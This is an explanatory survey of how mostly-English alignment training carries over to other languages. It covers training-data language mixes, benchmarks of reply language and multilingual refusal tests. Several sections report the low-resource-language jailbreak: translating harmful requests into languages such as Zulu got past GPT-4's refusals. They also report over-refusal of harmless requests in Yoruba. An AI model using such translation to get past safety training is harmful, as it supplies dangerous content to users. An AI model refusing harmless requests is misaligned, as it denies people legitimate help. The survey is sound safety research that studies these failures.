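# How alignment training done mostly in English carries over to other languages

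## How alignment training comes to be mostly English

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers turn it into an assistant with a second round of training, called alignment training, in which it learns to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and behave as the developer intends. Most of the examples in this training are in English, but people use the finished assistants in hundreds of languages. Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a behaviour trained in one language also appears in a language that the training left out. The extent of this transfer matters to anyone who uses an assistant in Hindi, Polish or Yoruba. Most of the research on it dates from 2023 or later.

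### Pretraining

In pretraining, the first round of training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. In doing so, it picks up grammar, facts and whatever languages the text contains. Nobody labels any of this text as an example of good or bad conduct.

Developers seldom publish the mix of languages in their pretraining data. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, is one of the few with published figures, and its data was 89.7% English. English made up 43.0% of the documents that Takase and Honda (2026) sampled from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. Their paper, *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimates the mix for other models. They gave each model only the marker that opens a text, had it generate 100,000 passages, and ran a language detector over the results. Among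 models from 2024 and 2025, the estimated share of English was 92.3% for Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, with most of Qwen's remainder in Chinese. When tested on two sizes of Llama 2, the method ranked the languages in roughly the published order (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match), which supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages.

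Takase and Honda also found a reason why developers might keep training mostly in English. Across the models they compared, Japanese scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests rose with the total computation spent on training, whatever the language of the text. Scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the computation spent on Japanese text in particular. The fits were loose, but they suggest that a developer who wants good results on the usual translated benchmarks gains little by adding Japanese, and that some abilities carry over from English while others need text in the language itself. It is still an open question whether conduct carries over from English or needs such text.

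### Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning

Alignment training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning follows, using pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. Some developers train a separate scoring model on these pairs and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the assistant's answers. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

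Outsiders can follow the language mix through these stages in the Swiss model family Apertus, because its developers publish all their training data. Apertus is a favourable case, since broad language coverage was a founding aim and the first version trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that multilingual web pages and PDF documents supplied 28.6% of the text tokens in the first two stages of that model's further pretraining and 18.0% in the third.

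The non-English share looks higher in SFT, where the categories labelled "multilingual" and "regional" hold 41% of 3.7 million text examples. That figure is probably too high. About 654,000 of the examples in these categories come from one collection, SmolTalk2, and the developers count only 219,000 of them in its eight-language part. The rest are in subsets with names like "rewrite" and "summarize". If those are in English, the non-English share falls to about 29%. The one set devoted to African languages has 7,339 examples, or 0.2% of the total.

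Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers came next. Of its 349,300 prompts, 50,000 were reasoning puzzles translated into 12 languages. This stage rewards correctness and has little effect on manners or refusals. In the preference data that followed, the share labeled multilingual fell to 2.4%, or 5,928 of 245,898 pairs, all from one source. Some of the general chat prompts may also be in other languages. A judge model (a language model that grades replies) scored the candidate answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. None of its written criteria covers the language of the reply.

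The smaller of the two Apertus models then went through a short final stage of training on the values in the project's charter. The model answers a prompt, a judge given the charter criticizes the answer, and training moves the model towards the answer it would have given had it seen that criticism. The 8,354 prompts all come from a dataset whose name marks it as English. Xu and colleagues chose it over three other prompt sets because it aligned the model best with the charter. The stage most directly about values therefore appears to have used only English, although the project set out to serve many languages.

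The reuse of existing data helps to explain this. Xu and colleagues took their preference prompts from an existing open collection, and most open collections are in English. *Multi-SFT* (2026), which introduces half a million examples in five European languages, calls English-centricity a pervasive limitation of existing SFT resources. Even the final SFT data for Evon, the model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), were 64.0% English. Safety data are even more skewed towards English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 publications that found a growing language gap in safety research.

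### What English examples leave undecided

Suppose that every example in an alignment set looks like this one. Someone asks, in English, how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt, and the model answer gives sound advice in English. At least two rules fit:

- A: answer helpfully, in the language of the question.
- B: answer helpfully, in English.

Training works by computing a loss, a number that grows as the model makes the example answers less probable, and then adjusting the model to lower it. Write $D$ for the set of English examples and $L_D$ for the loss on it. For every question $x$ in $D$, rules A and B give the same reply, so

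$$A(x) = B(x) \text{ for all } x \in D \quad \Rightarrow \quad L_D(A) = L_D(B).$$

This holds however large $D$ is. A million more English questions about laundry would not favour either rule. The two rules produce different responses only when someone asks about the stain in Turkish, which happens after training is over.

The English fine-tuning examples don't by themselves determine whether a model will answer a Turkish prompt in Turkish or in English. Pretraining favors Turkish, because text that begins in Turkish usually continues in Turkish. Fine-tuning may favor English, because one easy way to make thousands of English answers more probable is to make English more probable everywhere. Which effect is stronger can differ from model to model.

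A single Turkish question with a Turkish answer is evidence against rule B, but not against a third rule, "answer in English unless the question is in Turkish". Adding more languages to the data eliminates more of the possible rules, but no alignment set covers every language, so more than one rule will always remain possible for the languages left out.

Refusal training has the same gap. A set of English requests for bomb-making instructions, each with a polite refusal, fits both the rule "refuse to help build bombs" and the narrower rule "refuse to help build bombs when the request is in English". Preference pairs do not help if both answers in each pair are in English, because the comparison never penalises an answer for being in the wrong language.

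### Three ways transfer can fail

The most visible failure is a reply in the wrong language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) calls this language confusion and introduces a benchmark for it. A model given an Arabic prompt may answer entirely in English, switch languages for some lines, or insert single foreign words into an Arabic sentence. If the wrong language is nearly always the same one, usually English, the model has a default-language bias. Before chatbots, machine translation researchers had already seen this problem in systems trained on many language pairs, and called it off-target translation. When asked to translate between a pair absent from training, these systems often translated into the wrong language, frequently English.

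A second kind of failure concerns refusal. The model may answer harmful requests that it declines in English, or decline harmless ones (over-refusal). The first problem drew attention when Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, got past GPT-4's refusals by machine-translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. They blamed "mismatched generalization", meaning that the model's safety training had not reached those languages even though its abilities had. *All Languages Matter* (2023) compared four models across languages and found some evidence that English safety training carries over, though too little to make training in other languages unnecessary.

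Counting only refusals of harmful requests can make a model look cautious when it is refusing almost indiscriminately. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals hardly distinguished between the two.

Changes of tone and judgement are harder to spot. For example, an assistant might object, with reasons, when a user writing in English describes a plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine, but congratulate a user who describes the same plan in another language. The second reply is in the right language and there was nothing to refuse, but the advice is different. A single conversation will rarely reveal this, since few people ask the same question in two languages.

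These failures can occur separately. For example, a model may respond to a harmful Zulu request with a refusal in English, which is safe but in the wrong language, or with harmful instructions in fluent Zulu. A result about one failure is therefore weak evidence about the other two, and training that fixes one may leave the others unchanged.

### What counts as a low-resource language

Studies of transfer usually sort languages into high-, medium- and low-resource groups by how much text or software exists for them, though not all studies sort them the same way.

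A common measure of a language's resources is its share of web text. Aziz and colleagues count a language as high-resource if it has more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium between 0.1% and 1%, and low below 0.1%. By this measure, Polish is high-resource, Hindi and Arabic are medium, and Yoruba is low. The shares are estimates, since Common Crawl detects each page's language automatically. They also describe the web at large, and the shares in a developer's filtered selection from it may be quite different.

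The main alternative is a scale that Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2020, which runs from class 0 (fewest resources for language technology) to class 5 (most). Neither measure follows the number of speakers. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists Yoruba, with 47 million speakers, in class 2 and Belarusian, with 5.1 million, in class 3. Thai, which Aziz and colleagues call medium-resource, is also in class 3. Ivanova nevertheless treats Belarusian as low-resourced, citing the shortage of datasets until recently and the dominance of Russian in daily life, education and the media in Belarus.

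Studies disagree about how to classify widely spoken languages too. Yong and colleagues list Hindi and Arabic as high-resource. Polish is high-resource by web share, but an earlier study that Ivanova re-examines used it as an example of a mid- or low-resource language. Two papers can therefore report averages for "low-resource languages" and have few languages in common. Comparing results for individual languages across studies is safer than comparing results by tier.

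### Two hypotheses

Alignment training might teach a model habits that apply in every language. Multilingual models seem to represent much of a sentence's meaning independently of its language. If a model learns to refuse requests based on that shared representation, English examples would be enough whenever it understands the request. Alternatively, the habits might depend on features of the training languages, such as English phrasing, in which case other languages would need their own examples.

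The hypotheses make different predictions about three kinds of evidence. The last row of the table concerns the refusal direction. To compute it, researchers record a model's internal state (a long list of numbers) on many harmful and many harmless prompts, average the states for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

| Kind of evidence | If all languages share the habits | If the habits belong to the training languages |
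|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | Conduct holds wherever the model understands the language well; gaps follow gaps in comprehension | Conduct weakens outside the alignment languages, even where the model is fluent |
| Training experiments | English-only training changes other languages nearly as much as English; damage done in one language spreads to the rest | Gains and damage stay mostly in the languages used, and perhaps their close relatives |
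| Measurements inside the network | A refusal direction computed from English also controls refusal in other languages | Each language has its own direction, or none where alignment data were missing |

A model may refuse less often in Yoruba or Zulu because it understands the language poorly or because its alignment data lacks safety examples in that language. The drop in refusals alone doesn't show which, since languages with little web text tend to be both the ones a model understands worst and the ones missing from its alignment data. Tests in languages that the model handles well but that its alignment data barely includes are more informative, as are experiments that change the alignment data while holding the model fixed.

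The answer could also be mixed. A model could have one sense of harm shared by all its languages but link it to refusal more strongly in English than in Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues point out that when a model answers a harmful request, the reply doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and failed to act on it. The three failures may also have different explanations. Refusals could depend on a mechanism shared across languages, while the choice of reply language, or the readiness to contradict a user, depends on learned patterns specific to each language.

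## Tests of reply language in released models

A reply in the wrong language is easier to test for than a weakened refusal or a change of tone, because a program can identify a text's language without judging its content. Marchisio and colleagues used this kind of check in their Language Confusion Benchmark, which later studies have reused or adapted. The benchmark covers 15 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. Each accounts for more than 0.1% of web text, so none is low-resource by that measure.

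### The prompts

The benchmark has 2,600 same-language prompts, which should be answered in the language of the question even though they don't specify a reply language. A model that has learned to "answer helpfully, in English" will fail all of these except the English ones. Another 4,500 cross-language prompts are written in English but include an instruction to answer in another language, such as "Respond in French". These are harder because nearly all of the input is in English and only a few words specify the reply language.

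Some of the same-language prompts are questions that people wrote in their own language, including 400 that Marchisio and colleagues commissioned in Spanish, French, Japanese and Korean. Others are translations, some of which fluent speakers corrected. Two of the three cross-language sets contain short everyday requests, with median lengths of 15 and 18 words. The third contains "complex" prompts with a median length of 159 words. One of these gives the model a text and asks it to extract the statistical techniques mentioned, write five fill-in-the-blank questions and summarize the text in 100 words, all in Turkish.

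Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts that were likely to mislead an automatic checker. These included questions with one-word answers, requests for lists, code or equations, and questions about things like American brands or national parks, whose English names could look like errors in a Hindi reply.

### The scores

The checker splits each reply at line breaks and runs fastText, a program that guesses what language a text is in, on every line of more than four words. Its guesses are less reliable on shorter lines.

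No existing tool could identify the language of single words well enough, so the word check uses two rough rules. In Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian replies, it looks for English dictionary words, leaving out capitalized entries because many are names or acronyms. In replies in languages written in the Latin alphabet, it looks for characters from outside that alphabet. It therefore flags a Chinese character in a German sentence but not an English word.

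A single slip fails the whole reply. Marchisio and colleagues chose this strict rule because even one foreign word can jar the reader or make a sentence unintelligible. Let $R$ be the set of all replies, $E_L$ the replies with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ the replies with at least one wrong word. The line-level pass rate (LPR) and word-level pass rate (WPR) are

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}.$$

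The word-level rate covers only replies that have already passed by line. Otherwise a reply entirely in English would count as an error twice. The harmonic mean of the two rates gives a combined score, the language confusion pass rate (LCPR):

$$\text{LCPR} = \frac{2 \times \text{LPR} \times \text{WPR}}{\text{LPR} + \text{WPR}}.$$

Suppose a model gives 100 replies that should be in Korean. If 80 of them pass by line, the line-level rate is 0.80. If 76 of those 80 also pass by word, the word-level rate is 76/80, or 0.95. The combined score is then 2 × 0.80 × 0.95 / 1.75, or about 0.87, which is higher than the 0.76 share of replies that were free of errors.

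The harmonic mean keeps the combined score low when the word-level rate is misleadingly high. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one entirely in Arabic, its word-level rate is 100%, but its combined score is 2%.

### Results from 2024

In 2024, models from different developers varied widely in how reliably they replied in the target language. When prompted in that language, Llama 3 70B had a line-level pass rate of 46.0%, Mistral Large 69.9% and GPT-4o 98.9%. Llama 3.1 70B, the next release in Meta's series, scored 99.0%.

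Llama 3's results varied widely by language. It passed on 98.3% of Spanish prompts and 95.5% of Portuguese ones, but on 31.0% of German, 8.0% of Chinese and none of the Korean. So it had learned something between "answer in the language of the question" and "answer in English", which worked for some European languages. The amount of available text can't explain the pattern, since German has far more of it than Portuguese. Inability to write the languages can't explain it either, because the base models, before alignment training, rarely replied in the wrong language.

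Llama 3.1's pass rate fell from 99.0% to 81.4% when an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, and to 51.5% when that language was Korean. GPT-4o's fell less, to 92.4%. A model can therefore learn to reply in the user's language and still often miss an explicit request for a different one.

Complex prompts had the lowest pass rates for all 12 models. Llama 3.1 passed on 91.0% of the prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations and on 67.7% of the complex ones. Marchisio and colleagues found no clear pattern when they sorted the complex prompts by length, so they attributed the difficulty to complexity. Part of the difficulty may come from the scoring. If a prompt asks for technical terms from an English text, a good Turkish answer might list those terms in English and fail.

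Stray words were a smaller problem than whole lines of English. On same-language prompts in non-Latin scripts, every model except Mixtral 8x7B (73.7%) averaged a word-level pass rate of at least 93%.

### Newer models on the same benchmark

Cohere, where Marchisio and colleagues built the benchmark, reran the cross-language prompts for *Command A* (2025), its report on the model of that name. The table compares those scores with the 2024 ones. All scores are line-level pass rates in percent, averaged over languages.

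| Model | Same-language prompts, 2024 | Cross-language prompts, 2024 | Cross-language prompts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 91.3 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | – |
| Mistral Large 2 | – | – | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 88.9 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Command A | – | – | 93.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | – | – | 93.0 |
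| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 91.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | – | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | – | 90.6 |

By 2025 most large models scored around 90% or a little above, and Mistral Large 2 was the exception. The order within that group means little. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower in 2025 than in 2024, perhaps because Cohere tested a different version, and most of the scores in the last column fall within a range of that size. Cohere also designed the benchmark, and its own models top the list, though its older Command R+ Refresh beat the newer Command A.

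Indonesian was the lowest-scoring language for six of the nine models in the 2025 comparison, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet (78.9%) and GPT-4o (80.9%). Models from different companies are unlikely to share a weakness in a language with so many speakers and so much text. More likely, fastText misidentifies some Indonesian lines as Malay, which is very similar. If so, even a flawless model would score below 100%, and the last few points may not reflect errors by the models.

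### Stray characters and low-resource languages

As replies wholly in the wrong language became rarer, researchers turned to smaller slips. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a translation test designed to provoke such slips and counted the replies that contained at least one character from the wrong script. Stray Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat and 1.06% from DeepSeek-v3.1. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate, at 5.07%. It also put stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 2.27% of replies, while Claude Sonnet 4 had none. Zhang and colleagues work on the Qwen team, so bias towards their own product can't explain the ranking.

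These percentages are not comparable with the benchmark's pass rates, because counting characters misses mix-ups between languages that share a script, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Translation also gives the model an unusually clear instruction about which language to write in.

The best recent evidence for low-resource languages comes from *BabelArena* (2026), which tests models as agents that carry out tasks over many steps. It compared five models, including Claude-Opus-4.8, GPT-5.6-Terra and Qwen-3.8-Max. Every model's language consistency, which measures how well it kept to the target language, was 3.7 to 14.8 points lower in the benchmark's low-resource group than in its high-resource group. Consistency was also much worse on one set of planning tasks than on the other tasks.

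Task completion also fell in the low-resource languages, so models may fail to keep to a language partly because they know it poorly. But being good at a task in a language and keeping to that language seem to be partly separate skills. Claude-Opus-4.8 completed the most tasks in all three resource groups, but GPT-5.6-Terra was the most consistent in its language. Qwen-3.8-Max had the best accuracy on the two sets of tasks that needed the most reasoning but lagged on language consistency.

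Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, found something similar in much smaller models. They ran the Language Confusion Benchmark on six models of 4 billion parameters or fewer, putting four worked examples in each prompt and varying the language of the examples. On ordinary tasks such as topic classification, the models largely agreed on which pairs of languages worked well together. They agreed much less on which pairs led to replies in the wrong language, and models of the same family agreed most. Success on the ordinary tasks also did not reliably predict language confusion. The results point to how each developer trained its models rather than to the languages themselves, because a problem with the languages should make different families fail in the same places.

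### Scores with the same name

Scores are hard to compare across studies because each study counts errors differently. For example, a 100-word Korean reply with one English word in the middle of a line would probably pass the original benchmark's line-level test and fail its word-level test. It would pass under the measure in *LinguaMap* (2026), which uses only the reply's main language. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) averages the share of wrong-language tokens in each reply, so the English word would add very little to the error rate.

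*TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that models still often fail to reply consistently in the intended language. Its "word pass rate" is the share of all words that pass, not of replies, so the Korean reply would score 99%. A model that made one such slip in each 100-word reply would also score 99%, but would score zero on the original word-level rate. *TLPO* also has a separate response pass rate, which fails any reply containing a confused word and is closer to the original rate.

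Unlike the original benchmark, *LinguaMap* also records whether the answer is correct. It can therefore distinguish a model that solves a problem but explains it in the wrong language from one that writes in the right language but gets the answer wrong. On the original benchmark, a model could pass with a fluent but nonsensical reply in Hindi.

### Retrieved documents in another language

Many assistants search for documents and put passages from them in the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Because much of the web is in English, a search for an Arabic question often returns English passages. The Language Confusion Benchmark has no prompts of this kind.

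In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) tested how the language of retrieved passages affects the language of the reply in two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They translated 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, along with the answers, passages and instructions, into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, and had people check the translations. They then changed only the language of the passages, while the prompt still told the model which language to use.

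When the questions and passages were both in Chinese, 92.0% of replies were in Chinese. When the passages were in English instead, the figure fell to 68.4%. English passages reduced the share of replies in the question's language the most, and replies to English questions were the least affected by passages in other languages. When the models left the question's language, they mostly switched to English, even if the passages were in Arabic or Russian and nothing in the prompt was in English. This shows a default-language bias rather than simple copying of the passages' language.

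Li and colleagues argue that the models understood the material and switched to the wrong language only while writing. They tested this by translating the wrong-language replies back into the target language and scoring them again for overlap with the correct answer. For Llama 3 8B, with Chinese questions and English passages, the score rose from 0.182 to 0.263. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated 54.7% of the replies in this condition as matching the correct answer in meaning. This suggests that the model often understood the material, but it may have misunderstood it in many of the other cases.

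The drift may also be smaller than it looks. In a sample of the wrong-language replies, about 55% to 74% differed mainly in how they wrote a name. Many questions in these datasets have names as answers, and a Chinese reader may not mind seeing a foreign actor's name in Latin letters. Marchisio and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out questions with one-word answers.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt improved the answers but weakened the models' hold on the language. With Russian as the target, the overlap score rose from 0.193 to 0.373, while the share of replies in Russian fell from 99.1% to 89.5%. The examples were themselves in Russian, so they should have made the expected language clearer. Li and colleagues suggest that they led the models to reason at greater length, which gave them more chances to slip. (The language of that reasoning is a subject of its own.)

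### Long conversations

The benchmark also uses single questions, while real conversations can run for dozens of turns. Direct tests of reply language over long conversations are still missing, so the evidence comes from tests of other kinds of instruction. *DIAL* (2026) combined ten requests into one conversation and tested whether models kept including a given concept in their replies. When only the first turn contained the instruction, one fine-tuned model stopped including the concept from the second turn on, even though its training had included earlier, unrelated turns.

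Reply language might hold up better than this, because many users write every message in the language they want back, which gives the model fresh evidence each time. The *DIAL* result is more worrying for someone who writes in English and asked for Turkish replies only once, an hour ago. Most of the models in the 2025 comparison failed to follow between 5% and 10% of such requests even when the instruction was in the same message.

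### What the checks miss

Marchisio and colleagues cut replies off at 100 tokens, so a model that writes two paragraphs of good Korean and then switches to English will pass. Longer replies are more likely to fail, because one slip fails the whole reply. If each line had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, 90% of ten-line replies would pass ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$) but only 61% of fifty-line replies ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). Real slips are probably not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect. The amount of text tested also varies between models, because 100 tokens hold more text in some models than in others and some models give shorter answers. Models with less text tested have fewer chances to fail.

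The benchmark tests only standard languages. A user in Casablanca who writes in Moroccan Arabic may get a reply in the formal Arabic of news broadcasts, and the checker will pass it. *Command A* includes a separate test of four Arabic dialects, where a higher score means the model kept closer to the dialect. Command R+ Refresh, which had the best average line-level pass rate in the 2025 table, had the worst dialect scores of the nine models: 1.9 when prompted in dialect and 6.1 when asked in English to reply in dialect. Command A scored 24.2 and 33.5. A near-perfect pass rate for Arabic is therefore weak evidence that a model answers people in the Arabic they speak.

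Some mixing of languages is correct. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of technical terms such as "Python" in non-English text, code with Chinese comments, and language lessons, where a reply must quote one language and explain it in another. A fixed rule can't separate these from mistakes. The English-word check in the original benchmark would fail a Hindi reply for using an everyday English loanword if the word is in the check's dictionary, but loosening the rule would let real errors through. Filtering out prompts about code and American brands reduces false alarms, but it also removes cases where users need the model to mix languages well.

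People also mix languages in their own messages. *OLA* (2026) tested prompts that combine English with Korean, Chinese or Indonesian. Most failures came when an English reply was expected, while replies in the other languages were fairly stable. This reverses the usual bias towards English and suggests that a few words of Korean can be enough to stop a model from replying in English. The right reply language is less certain for the Chinese and Indonesian prompts, because the researchers checked the mixture of languages themselves but did not survey a large group of people about which language they would want in return.

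## Tests of refusal across languages

Tests of refusal give a model the same harmful requests in several languages, and a person or a judge model labels the answers. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer. For low-resource languages, published rates run from under 1% to 79%, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers choose requests and count failures differently.

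### The first tests, in 2023

Yong and colleagues took 520 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions in English, and machine-translated them into 12 languages. People then labelled each of GPT-4's replies as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. The table gives the percentages for English and eight of the 12 languages.

| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
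| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Thai | 10.4 | 86.0 | 3.7 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| Italian | 0.6 | 99.2 | 0.2 |
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

The paper is best known for a figure of 79%, the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). This is higher than any figure in the table because it combines the four languages, which averaged 35% individually. If success in one language had been unrelated to success in another, the combined figure would have been 84%. The actual figure is close to that, so the requests GPT-4 answered differed to a large extent from one language to another. By the same measure, the four mid-resource languages reached 22% and the four high-resource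 ones 11%.

A low refusal rate does not necessarily mean a high rate of harm. GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the requests in Hmong, but two thirds of its replies were unclear. Often it just named the language or translated the request into English.

GPT-4 refused more than 90% of requests in Hindi and Italian, so its refusals mostly held in languages it could use well. The refusals may have transferred from English, or OpenAI may have trained the model on refusals in those languages. Yong and colleagues acknowledge that their work shows how the safeguards fail but doesn't explain why.

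Two other studies from 2023 had similar results. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests, most of them from records of Anthropic's testers trying to provoke bad replies. Human translators produced the versions in other languages, so machine translation errors can't explain the results. With both ChatGPT and GPT-4, requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as requests in high-resource ones.

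XSafety, the benchmark from *All Languages Matter*, covers 14 kinds of safety problem in ten languages. All four models in that study were less safe in every other language than in English. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), which later described the same experiment, lists Bengali, Hindi and Japanese as the three least safe languages and attributes this to how little text in them the pretraining data contained. That explanation is odd for Japanese, which has far more web text than Bengali or Hindi.

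### Ten models in 79 languages

The widest recent test, Migone's *Global Security Blind Spots* (2026), covers English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone gave translated requests to ten widely used models and counted only requests the model had handled safely in English. After translation, the models gave unsafe replies to an average of 21.9% to 44.4% of these requests, depending on the model.

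Welo Data, which sells multilingual evaluations, has described what appears to be the same test. According to its *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), the prompts came from AdvBench, MultiJail and three other public sets and covered 14 categories of harm. Commercial software translated them, people checked samples of the translations, and an automated grader labelled more than 210,000 replies. That is about 266 prompts for each model in each language.

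From English to the low-resource languages, the share of unsafe replies rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in the worst-affected models and by 6 to 9 points in a less affected group. Some models changed even less, but only because they were already unsafe in English. A low unsafe rate in English for one category of harm did not ensure a low rate in other languages. For hate and discrimination, Welo Data (2026) reports unsafe rates below 10% in English and 40–50% in several low-resource languages.

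The odds of an unsafe reply were 60–90% higher in the Niger-Congo family (which includes Yoruba and Zulu) and the Nilo-Saharan family than in low-resource Indo-European languages. The difference in rates is smaller than the difference in odds. If 25% of replies in an Indo-European language were unsafe, the rate in the other two families would be about 35% to 39%. Welo Data found no meaningful effect of word order and suggests that the differences between families follow the amount of data available in each.

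Poor translation is another possible explanation. Migone found that the models broadly agreed on which language families were riskiest, but that this shared ranking was confounded with failed translations, so a family could look dangerous because the software garbled its languages. The ranking also varied from model to model, and that variation remained after every control Migone applied. All the models received the same translations, so translation alone can't explain the variation, and how each developer built its model must matter too.

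### Two small tests of single models

The 79-language study pools so much data that it is hard to see how any one model behaved. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, describes a test small enough to run on a laptop in about two hours. Llama 3.1 8B was given each of 75 requests from HarmBench, another public set, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small judge model labelled none of the 75 English replies unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 replies in the other languages (9.3%).

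Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance with probability 0.0013. That calculation treats the 375 replies as independent, but they answer the same 75 requests, five replies to each. Comparing one language at a time with English avoids this problem. Tagalog had the fewest unsafe replies, 5 of 75, and a gap that size from English would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, if the labels are right. No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba labels, for example.

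Most of the failures came from HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which include a passage of background text. In the five other languages, 24 of 125 contextual requests (19%) drew unsafe replies, compared with 11 of 250 plain requests (4%). Testing only plain requests would have given less than half the overall failure rate.

Gaikwad also ran 25 requests about copyrighted text but dropped them from the results. Llama 3.1 would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so including these requests would have made English look less safe for a reason unrelated to refusal.

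Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports a much larger gap in West African languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. Each language was tested with only 14 requests, so one request accounts for about seven percentage points, more than the difference between Yoruba and Igbo.

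The design probably exaggerates the gap with English, because the requests differed in framing as well as language. Faruna wrote the West African requests directly in each language and gave them a cultural, historical or fictional framing, but left the English ones blunt. Faruna reports that Gemini also mostly refused English requests with such framing, but gives no refusal rate.

The scoring adds to the problem. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an English phrase such as "I cannot" or had fewer than 20 words, so a long, polite refusal in Igala would have counted as compliance. Faruna also defines a measure of the share of English refusals lost in another language, but the published values are just the differences between the two languages' refusal rates. Faruna reports 0.55 for Igala, while the formula yields 0.61. Faruna documents one case of harmful compliance in each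 of the four languages, so the failures do occur, but their frequency is much less certain.

### Models that hardly vary

Comparisons of several models show that a gap between languages is not inevitable. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured attack success rates for eight open models on translated requests from the WildGuard test set. The table shows the rates for six of the languages, in percent. Apertus is the Swiss model family whose training data were described earlier.

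| Model | English | Dutch | Chinese | Bulgarian | Albanian | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 31B | 1.6 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Olmo 32B | 4.1 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 17.6 | 3.9 |
| Llama 70B | 11.9 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Apertus 8B | 6.3 | 10.6 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 13.0 | 7.8 |
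| Apertus 70B | 4.3 | 12.2 | 15.5 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.7 |

Qwen 27B and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, stayed below 1% in all six languages. Olmo's rate was four times as high in Albanian as in English. Its Amharic rate was slightly below its English rate, but it may not have been safer in Amharic, since a model that writes a language badly may be unable to give a useful harmful answer. Apertus 70B got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts, so its Amharic score is based on fewer replies. Llama answered more harmful requests in English than in most of the other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 22 of 61 cases.

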